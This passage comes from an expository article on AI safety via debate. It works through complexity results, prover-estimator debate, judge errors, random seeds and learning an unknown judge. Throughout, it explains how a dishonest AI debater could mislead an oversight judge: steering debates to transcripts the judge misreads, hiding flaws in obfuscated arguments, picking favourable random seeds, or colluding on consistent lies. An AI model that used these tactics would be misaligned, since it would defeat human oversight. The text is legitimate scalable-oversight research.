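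The definition adds three limits to the triple of programs (A, B, V) from the first section. In a (P, V, q)-debate protocol, the honest players' programs run in time P, the judge runs in time V, and the judge asks the oracle at most q questions. The dishonest player may still have unlimited time. The honest player no longer has to win every debate, but Alice must win with probability at least c > 1/2 when the answer is yes and at most s < 1/2 when it is no. The debate is *doubly* efficient if P is polynomial and the judge runs in far less time than the honest players, with q ideally a constant.

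Their Theorem 5.1 covers any problem that a machine with an oracle can decide in time T with memory S. Such a problem has a debate in which

- the honest debaters need time O(T log T),
- the judge needs time O(S log T), and
- the judge asks O(1) questions, a number that doesn't grow with T.

The protocol is the midpoint debate, and an honest Alice records her run of M so that she doesn't have to repeat it. The debaters' time includes an extra factor of log T for keeping track of M's position in memory. The judge reads about log₂ T configurations of S bits each and checks one step, which may involve asking a person one question. For a computation of a billion steps with a million bits of memory, the judge reads about 30 midpoints, or 30 million bits. Without the debate, people might have to answer up to a billion questions.

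With cross-examination, Alice can write out the whole computation and Bob can point to a wrong step. The judge's time then falls to O(ℓ log T), where ℓ is the length of a question to the oracle, and no longer depends on S.

A judge who tosses coins can decide every PSPACE problem with Alice alone. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that these one-player proofs need a precise mathematical definition of the task, and that the theorems behind them can fail when a computation consults a black box. With two debaters, the judge can put the disputed question to a person.

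### When people's answers vary

Different people may answer the same question differently. Suppose a model is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and has to leave out any with a clear methodological flaw. For some study, three quarters of the people asked might see such a flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore have a second protocol, in which each step of M may be random:

1. Alice states the probability p that the next bit is 1.
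2. Alice and Bob each choose a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's choice. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If either player chose at random, the result is random.
3. The next bit is 1 if this result is at most p, and otherwise 0.
4. Bob may stop the debate and dispute p. The judge then asks people the question many times and compares the share of 1s with p. Bob wins if the difference is too large, and otherwise Alice wins.

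If Bob never stops the debate, the last bit is the verdict.

Alice could make every probability slightly wrong, by too little for the judge to notice, and the errors could add up over a long computation. The theorem therefore requires M to be *K-Lipschitz*. Roughly, if the probability of each human answer changes by at most ε, the probability that M outputs yes may change by at most Kε. A computation that outputs a single human answer unchanged has K = 1. For one that uses 100 human answers and outputs yes only if all of them are yes, K is about 100.

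Under this condition, honest debaters need time O(K²T log T), and the judge asks O(K²) questions. An honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 when the answer is yes, and a dishonest one wins with probability at most 2/5 when it is no. Taking the majority result of about 130 debates would bring the chance of error below 1%.

The number of questions doesn't depend on T, the number of steps in the computation, but it can still be very large. In the printed protocol, the judge asks 192d² × ln 100 times, where d is 150K rounded up. That is about 20 million questions to settle one dispute when K = 1, and about 200 billion when K = 100. A more careful analysis could presumably reduce these numbers, although the factor K² would remain unless the method changed. The protocol saves questions only if K is much smaller than √T.

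Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved this result in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They did so mainly to learn Lean. The Lean version leaves out Theorem 5.1. It also doesn't cover the step in which Alice and Bob choose numbers, because it uses an outside source of randomness. Its constants differ from those in the paper, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust the Lean ones.

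### The price of a fixed computation

Theorem 5.1 holds for any T, but if T is exponential, the honest debaters need exponential time. Debates are doubly efficient only for polynomial-time computations, whereas the 2018 theorem covers all of PSPACE. An extension handles problems in NP by having Alice state a witness first. The honest debaters receive the witness as part of their input, so their running time doesn't include finding it.

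Even a polynomial number of steps can be too many. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a post about the 2023 paper, describes a model that learned efficient shortcuts during training. Such a model may answer a question in a few steps that no person can judge, while a version of those steps that people could check would be far too long to write out.

Recursion reliably gets around this only if Bob can tell which step is wrong. Suppose the model's own reasoning has 1,000 steps, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person can judge. Writing out everything takes a million steps. If Alice writes out her 1,000 steps and expands only the one Bob disputes, she writes 2,000. But she may use steps whose truth neither debater knows. If she hides one wrong answer among 1,000 such steps, Bob has to either guess which it is or expand them all, which takes as many steps as writing out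 everything.

The post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can solve the kind of question she relies on. He would give her a similar question, built so that he already knows its answer. This works only in some cases.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) proposed a different solution in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, where Bob only has to state how likely each part of the argument is to be true, instead of finding the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) give the full protocol and a corrected theorem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. In this debate Alice, the prover, may answer either yes or no, and Bob, the estimator, doesn't have to defend the opposite answer.

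1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob states the probability that the correct answer is yes. A trusted random source then draws yes or no with that probability. Alice receives a small starting reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice splits the claim into q subclaims. She also says whether Bob's probability for the claim was too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. Together these imply a new probability for the original claim.
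4. If the new probability differs from his old one in the direction that Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses in proportion.
5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with Bob's probability for it.
6. After d rounds, they reach a claim simple enough for human judgement. The verdict counts as 1 or 0, and Alice gains or loses the difference between it and Bob's probability, again depending on whether she predicted the direction.

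Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The gains in step 4 are averages because the protocol draws one combination at random from Bob's distribution. There is no single winner, and training would reward each player according to the total.

Suppose Alice says that RSA-2048 is prime. Bob gives this a probability of 0, so she gets no starting reward. She splits the possible divisors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no divisor. Bob says that exactly one of these ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each claim a 90% probability of being true, but the probability that all ten are true is still 0, so his estimates are consistent and Alice gains nothing.

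Alice now has to pick a range and predict whether 90% is too high or too low. If she says "too low" and the judge could check the whole range, she would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 once, so her average gain would be 0. If they continue to smaller ranges, Bob can spread the remaining doubt in the same way. Alice can gain on average only if she knows more than Bob does about where the flaw is.

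Bob has to give probabilities for combinations of claims because separate estimates would lose information. If ten independent claims each had a 90% probability, all ten would be true about 35% of the time. That would contradict Bob's original estimate of 0, and Alice could exploit the difference.

### Which true arguments survive

An honest Alice now has a harder task. Suppose her claim is true and depends on ten true subclaims. A dishonest Bob can again say that exactly one of them is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. His estimate for the conclusion is completely wrong, but his estimate for each subclaim is off by only 0.1, so Alice can gain little from any one of them.

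Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a reward only for arguments that are *ρ-stable*, where the number ρ measures how quickly errors grow. Suppose we replace the correct answers to the subclaims with random answers, each wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρε. This must hold however the errors are correlated, and at every point the debate might reach.

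If a conclusion needs ten true subclaims, ρ is 10, because one error placed at random overturns the conclusion, and each subclaim is then wrong with probability only 1/10. A conclusion that rests on a majority can be more stable. If eight of twelve studies find that a drug works, at least two of the eight must be wrong for the majority to disappear. Reversing two of them at random always removes the majority, and each of the eight is then wrong with probability 1/4. No method that always removes the majority can keep every study's chance of being wrong below 1/4, so ρ is 4, as it is for any number of studies when two thirds of them are favourable.

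The rewards grow by a factor of ρ per round, so a lie by Bob costs him more later than it saves him at the start. With the twelve studies and one round of splitting, the starting reward is 1/16, the stake in the first round is 1/4, and the stake in the final check is 1. Suppose Bob gives the true conclusion a probability of only 20%. This reduces Alice's average starting reward from 0.0625 to 0.0125, saving him 0.05. He then has two main options:

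- He can stay consistent by saying that each of the eight favourable studies has a 20% chance of being wrong. Alice picks one, the judge confirms that it is right, and she gains 0.2.
- He can tell the truth about the studies. Their implied probability for the conclusion is then 100% instead of 20%, and Alice gains a quarter of the difference, which is also 0.2.

Either way, he loses four times as much as he saved.

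The theorem has two parts. First, suppose that Alice can answer every subquestion in some ρ-stable argument. Honest play then earns her an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. If these conditions each hold on all but a fraction γ of questions, the guarantee covers all but 2γ. Second, for every strategy that Alice might use, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to

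(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is as small as the designer likes. So Alice does best by answering correctly. The second part doesn't require stability, which means that she can't profit from giving false answers by choosing fragile arguments. The protocol errs on the side of rejecting true arguments that are unstable.

This Bob is a circuit of size O(q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²) that can consult Alice's strategy at every gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe his effort as comparable to Alice's, but that depends on treating q as a small constant. With ten subclaims (q = 10), the factor 2^(3q) is about a billion. For wrong answers to hurt Alice noticeably, η also has to be well below 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/4,096 for ρ = 4 and five rounds.

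Their proof builds Bob by starting with equal probabilities and correcting them whenever a test based on Alice's strategy can distinguish his predictions from the truth. After a limited number of corrections, no such test is left. Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each correction requires knowing the truth. The proof therefore shows that a suitable Bob exists, but he has to be found by training. Since he has to be adapted to a particular Alice, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice.

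The protocol is most useful when ρ is much smaller than q. If Bob guessed where to look in an argument with five rounds of twelve subclaims each, he would find a single flaw once in 248,832 debates. With ρ = 4, a useful training signal appears after a number of debates proportional to 4⁵, or 1,024. But a midpoint debate splits each claim into two halves that must both be true, so ρ is 2, the same as q. After log₂ T rounds, the guaranteed reward is only 1/(2T), no better than guessing among T steps.

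The theorem is also limited to problems for which both yes and no answers have proofs that a polynomial-time procedure can check with access to human judgement, so it does not cover all of PSPACE. Its guarantee is an average over questions, so the result of one debate may be misleading.

An earlier preprint of the theorem mistakenly defined stability using conditional probabilities, but the proof works only with the overall probability of each subclaim. Chen, Li and Xun found the error, joined as co-authors, and corrected it in the July 2026 version.

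Barnes praised the technical work in a 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The problem remains in cases such as long mathematical proofs, where one false lemma can ruin the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring that such proofs be checkable by a computer, in Lean for example, and keeping prover-estimator debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

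## Judges that err, random processes and unknown judges

Prover-estimator debate helps a debater who can't find the flaw in an argument, but it still relies on a correct verdict at the end. In the theorem of Irving and colleagues, the verdict comes from a judge chosen to suit the problem. For any problem in PSPACE, "we can choose a polynomial time judge" so that optimal play solves it. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for a judge given in advance, such as a person.

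A judge given in advance still defines an answer to every question. The answer is yes if Alice has a winning strategy before that judge, and no if Bob has one. These answers can be false. In the earlier midpoint debate, each step replaces x with the remainder of 3x + 1 on division by 17. Starting from 1, the correct result after eight steps is 15, and the last step leads from 16 to 15. Suppose the judge believes that 49 leaves a remainder of 14. Alice can now defend the result 14 by telling the truth about every midpoint, and if she claims 15, Bob can lead the debate to the last step and win. Optimal play therefore gives the right answer for a computation in which 16 leads to 14, rather than for the original computation.

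Irving and colleagues suppose there is a threshold of judging ability above which only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do. They leave open whether people are above it. Their main worry is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. They suggest several remedies, including training, better instructions and a majority vote of several judges. If three judges each err 10% of the time, independently, their majority errs only 2.8% of the time. But voting doesn't help if all three share a false belief. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors.

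The same debate format can also help one judge and hurt another. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested judges on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%, although the drop may be due to chance.

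### One misread leaf

A single error can reverse the result. In the true four-variable formula from earlier sections, Alice wins by setting x₁ = 1 and then making x₃ the opposite of x₂. This strategy leads to one of four leaves, depending on Bob's choices.

| Bob's x₂ | Alice's x₃ | Bob's x₄ | Leaf (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
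| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 |

If the judge misreads any one of these as a win for Bob, Bob has a winning strategy. Suppose the misread leaf is 1, 0, 1, 0. If Alice opens with x₁ = 1, Bob sets x₂ = 0. If Alice then sets x₃ = 0, the second clause is false and she loses. If she sets x₃ = 1, Bob sets x₄ = 0 and the judge wrongly gives him the win. Opening with x₁ = 0 doesn't help Alice, because Bob can then win even with a perfect judge.

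If the judge errs at any of the other twelve leaves, the result under optimal play doesn't change. Bob should win at eleven of them, so an error there only gives Alice a win she doesn't need. Alice should win at the twelfth, (0, 1, 0, 0), but she never reaches it because she opens with x₁ = 1.

A judge who misreads only the leaf 1, 0, 1, 0 is right about 15 of the 16 transcripts, or 94%. Players who choose at random would reach that leaf in one debate out of 16, but a skilled Bob wins every time by steering the debate to it. The judge's accuracy on random transcripts is therefore a poor guide to how often the debate gives the right answer.

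This happens because the judge always errs on the same transcripts. If the judge instead had a 1% chance of erring on any transcript, Bob would have no particular transcript to steer towards, and optimal play would give the wrong answer 1% of the time.

The effect of a misread leaf also depends on the formula. In the false version, where the third clause is (x₂ ∨ ¬x₃), no single misread leaf reverses the result. Bob sets x₂ = 0 and also makes the last move, so Alice wins only if the judge misreads both leaves Bob can choose between, such as 1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 0, 0, 1.

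In a debate of 100 one-bit moves that Alice opens, a winning strategy for her has 2⁵⁰ leaves. If she has only one such strategy, a single error by the judge at any of these leaves lets Bob win. If the judge misreads one transcript in a million at random, we would expect about a billion errors among these leaves.

Alice is safer if she has several ways to win. Suppose the four-variable game starts with a dummy move by Alice, d = 0 or d = 1. The new tree contains two copies of the old one, so if the judge misreads a single leaf in one copy, Alice can choose the other. This helps only if she knows where the error is and the error is isolated. A judge who has some reason to misread the values 1, 0, 1, 0 will probably misread them whatever d is.

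### Making room for the judge's errors

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked, but did not answer, whether debates could still work if the judge is wrong about some questions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes a rule for this. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. The rule lets Bob replace the judge's answers with his own on up to that fraction of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any such set of errors.

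The rule protects against false claims but rejects some true ones. If Bob may mark one leaf in 16, Alice loses the four-variable game even though the formula is true and the judge makes no mistakes.

It is also unclear which questions the error fraction should refer to. People might be wrong on one in a thousand of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters could steer every debate to a question that people get wrong. According to the post, we can observe which questions debaters end up asking, but we may not know how to describe the normal ones. The limit on errors is an assumption for both sets of questions.

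A list of all the questions Bob marks could also be too long for the transcript. The post suggests instead asking a saved copy of Bob about each question, as in cross-examination. One can check that he doesn't mark too many by asking him about a random sample.

A commenter objected that Bob could mark every answer relevant to a particular claim, since those answers may cover only a tiny fraction of all questions. The commenter also asked how anyone would measure ε without knowing the true answers. One reply was to compare people's answers with those of larger expert teams who have more time. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it a little, which sets ε by what is practical instead of what is safe.

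In Li and colleagues' version of debate, Alice divides her claim into parts, and Bob either chooses a part to debate further or shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it, so Bob finds one more than a quarter of the time by picking at random. If she says that only 50 do, a single error is enough to overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 papers to find it. He wins by pointing out that her conclusion is this sensitive, even if she is right about every paper.

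*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) deals with a person who questions one model instead of judging a debate between two. Its guarantees depend on limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Each application has to supply both limits.

### When Alice can choose the noise

Even a perfect judge can be misled about a process that involves chance. Suppose the process is 100 tosses of a fair coin, and a configuration records the number of tosses and heads so far. Alice claims that all 100 tosses land heads, which has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. In a midpoint debate, she says there are 50 heads after 50 tosses. Whichever half Bob disputes, she again claims that every toss up to its midpoint lands heads, and they continue until one toss is left. The judge has no reason to reject her claim that this toss lands heads, since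 that happens half the time.

The midpoint debate treats a random process like a branching computation, so it decides only whether an outcome is possible. Irving and colleagues therefore say it works only for deterministic simulations.

In this example, Bob could answer that the number of heads grows far too steadily. With a fair coin, the number of heads ends up between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time. Irving and colleagues don't think such a telltale quantity always exists. They also consider letting Bob present a second plausible run that leads to a different conclusion. That could show that a single run doesn't settle the question, but a dishonest Bob could do the same to a reasonable run.

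A more general solution is to include a random seed in the question. For 100 tosses, the seed can list the results. For a simulation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, a list would be too long, so a fixed program has to compute each random choice from a short seed. The simulation is now deterministic, each midpoint has one correct value, and the theorem applies. Neither debater may choose the seed, because if Alice could try a billion seeds, she could expect to find one that produces a one-in-a-billion outcome.

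Irving and colleagues doubt that practical systems could learn to play the resulting debate, especially when the process is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow quickly. If an error doubles at each step, 100 steps multiply it by about 10³⁰. In a debate about weather, for example, a debater must reproduce the particular storm, or lack of one, that this seed generates. Knowing how often a storm follows certain conditions isn't enough. Both debaters also need arithmetic that rounds identically, which different graphics processors don't guarantee.

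One seed also gives only one sample. To show how likely an outcome is, Alice can instead state how many of the possible random sequences lead to it, as in the counting debates. For example, about 2.8% of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 coin tosses contain at least 60 heads. Alice states the exact number and defends it one toss at a time, until the judge only has to count the heads in one sequence. Nobody can choose the noise, because the debate is about all the sequences. The counts are easy to calculate for coins, but for a complicated simulation the debaters may have no better method than running it on every sequence.

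Defending even a simple statistic takes several rounds in this kind of debate. Alice needs about 20 rounds to defend the average of a million numbers by repeated halving. Irving and colleagues add that people would need an understandable way to refer to each subset of the data.

In the 2023 protocol for varying human judgements, both debaters contribute to each random draw, so that neither controls it.

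### Learning what the judge accepts

So far, the debaters have known how the judge decides. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who must learn this from the verdicts. The debaters know a set of possible judges but not which one they face. Each judge in the set defines a correct answer to every question through optimal play, just as the judge who was wrong about 49 did.

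There are T debates, each of which goes as follows:

1. The environment poses a question.
2. Alice proposes an answer, which may be yes or no.
3. Alice and Bob take turns making statements, Alice for her answer and Bob against it.
4. Both see whether the judge's verdict is yes or no.

Alice's proposed answer counts as a mistake if it differs from the one that optimal play would give. The debaters are not told about mistakes and see only the verdict, which may be wrong because one of them argued badly.

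In the first example, one question is repeated T times, and each player makes one statement, 0 or 1. One of Alice's two statements is good. If she makes it, the judge gives the correct answer whatever Bob replies. If she makes the other one, the judge repeats Bob's reply, with 1 meaning yes and 0 meaning no. There are four possible judges, since either answer may be correct and either statement may be good.

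Suppose first that each player tries to minimise the number of debates they lose in the worst case. Alice picks one of the four combinations of answer and statement at random, keeps it as long as it wins, and replaces it when it loses. On average, she loses at most 1.5 times. For Bob, the worst case is that Alice is right and argues well every time. He then loses all T debates whatever he does, so by this standard all his strategies are equally good. One of them is to agree with Alice. If she starts with the wrong answer and the bad statement, the judge repeats Bob's agreement, she wins, and she never changes her mind. This happens a quarter of the time, so the expected number of mistakes is at least T/4, or 250 in 1,000 debates. (She may also settle on this combination after losing once with another, which brings the expected number to about T/3.)

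Lechner and colleagues fix this by judging Bob on his *regret*, the number of debates he lost minus the number he couldn't have won. He can keep his regret at zero by always contradicting Alice. She then loses unless she gives both the correct answer and the good statement, and the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5.

More generally, the number of mistakes never exceeds the players' combined regret. There is no mistake when Alice gives the correct answer and argues so well that Bob can't win. In every other debate, one of the players loses and adds 1 to the total regret.

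The figure of T/4 depends on a worst-case standard. Ordinary training rewards Bob for the debates he actually wins, which would give him a reason to stop agreeing. But Irving and colleagues describe a similar danger. Once both debaters are honest, they may forget how to expose lies, and one of them can then start lying again and win for a while.

### Opponents and cooperators

Regret doesn't always prevent mistakes either. In Lechner and colleagues' second example, the questions are the whole numbers and one other question, e. The answer to every whole number is no, and the debaters know this. The answer to e is unknown, but the judge announces it after every debate about e, whatever the debaters said.

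Debates about whole numbers are hard to win, even though the answer is known. For each number, one of Alice's two possible statements is good, but she doesn't know which. If she makes the other one, Bob can get the judge to say yes. When every question is about a new number, she can only guess, and she loses half the time on average. No strategy can guarantee her an expected regret below T/2 over T questions.

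A strategy that guesses the answer to e at random every time has the same worst-case regret, so it also counts as optimal. If all T questions are e, this strategy makes T/2 mistakes on average, even though the judge announces the answer each time. Debaters who cooperate to minimise mistakes make at most one, because they remember the first announcement.

Lechner and colleagues conclude that training with cooperating debaters deserves more attention, but the example gives only weak support for this. An Alice who competes with Bob but remembers the answer to e also has a worst-case regret of at most T/2, and she makes at most one mistake. She can therefore learn while competing, although the objective doesn't require her to.

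Cooperators also need a reason to seek the truth. In the model, they share the goal of minimising mistakes, but a real training process can't reward them for this because the true answers are unknown. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but rejected the idea because the two could agree on a consistent set of lies. They chose opposing debaters so that each would have a reason to expose the other's lies.

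### How wrong verdicts multiply

For cooperating debaters, Lechner and colleagues define the *debate learning dimension* d, which measures how hard it is to learn from a given set of judges. They represent all possible histories as a tree. Each node gives the latest verdict and the next question, and each branch is an answer and a complete debate that the players might choose. Every path must be consistent with at least one judge in the set. At the end of a path, they count Alice's mistakes by the standard of each judge still consistent with it and take the largest count. A tree's depth is the smallest of these values over all its paths, and d is the largest depth of any tree.

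They prove that if every verdict follows the judge's true standard, d is exactly the number of mistakes the best deterministic cooperators make in the worst case. In the example with e, d is 1. If the debaters know the judge from the start, d is 0.

Now suppose up to k verdicts are wrong. For every d, Lechner and colleagues construct a set of judges for which the number of mistakes is on the order of kd. There is again one question, and each player chooses from 4d statements. One judge always says no. Each of the others has a different key statement and says yes if either player makes it. The correct answer is yes if a key statement exists and no otherwise.

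Without wrong verdicts, the cooperators can try two statements per debate, so 2d debates are enough to try them all. If Alice meanwhile alternates between yes and no, she makes at most d mistakes. But an adversary who can change k verdicts can hide the key statement the first k times someone makes it, so the debaters have to try every statement k + 1 times. With d = 10 and k = 5, the search grows from 20 debates to as many as 120, and the mistakes from 10 to as many as 60.

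The printed proof puts the expected number of mistakes at about kd or more, but it assumes "yes" and "no" are equally likely even after a long series of "no" verdicts, which is evidence that no key statement exists. A learner who therefore answers "no" until a "yes" verdict appears can reduce the expected number to about kd/2, so the result still holds up to a constant factor.

Lechner and colleagues also prove that randomising cooperators can always keep the expected number of mistakes to at most 16kd. The cooperators run 4k copies of a learner and give the majority's answer. A randomly chosen copy then conducts the debate, and only that copy receives the verdict. Each wrong verdict can therefore affect only one copy, so at least 3k are unaffected.

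In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each attempt, k wrong labels cause about k mistakes plus a smaller term, so the error rate approaches the rate of wrong labels. In debate learning, the error rate may stay much higher. In another of Lechner and colleagues' examples, the judge gives the correct answer for three of the four possible pairs of statements. If the debaters choose statements at random and follow the majority of past verdicts, they make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many debates they hold. But if a random third of the debates always end with the wrong verdict, a verdict is correct with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. The verdicts contain no information, and the debaters are wrong half the time, even though only a third of the debates were corrupted.

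### Will AI systems ever solve PSPACE problems?

Lechner and colleagues also object to using PSPACE as a model of what advanced AI can do. They appeal to the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a quantum Turing machine can efficiently simulate any physically possible computer. Most researchers believe that such machines can't efficiently solve the hardest instances of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no AI system can efficiently solve them either. When a system appears to solve an NP-hard problem, as AlphaFold does in predicting protein shapes, Lechner and colleagues think it has probably learned something about the instances that occur in nature. They conclude that research on supervising AI should focus on learning.

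A defender of the theorem can accept most of this. Irving and colleagues claimed only that supervision need not be what limits AI systems, not that these systems would solve every PSPACE problem. A judge that works for every instance also works for those that arise in practice, however the debaters found their moves. The midpoint debate is also useful for problems far easier than the hardest in PSPACE. Arbitrum disputes concern computations that ordinary computers have already run, and the 2023 theorem covers debaters who work in polynomial time.

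The defender can add that the learning problem arises only when the judge is unknown. In the theorem, the judge is a published program, so d is 0. This reply fails for human judges, because nobody can publish the rule a person decides by. But limited computing power is then also an obstacle to learning, because Lechner and colleagues count only mistakes, and their optimal learner chooses each answer by searching through every way future debates could go.
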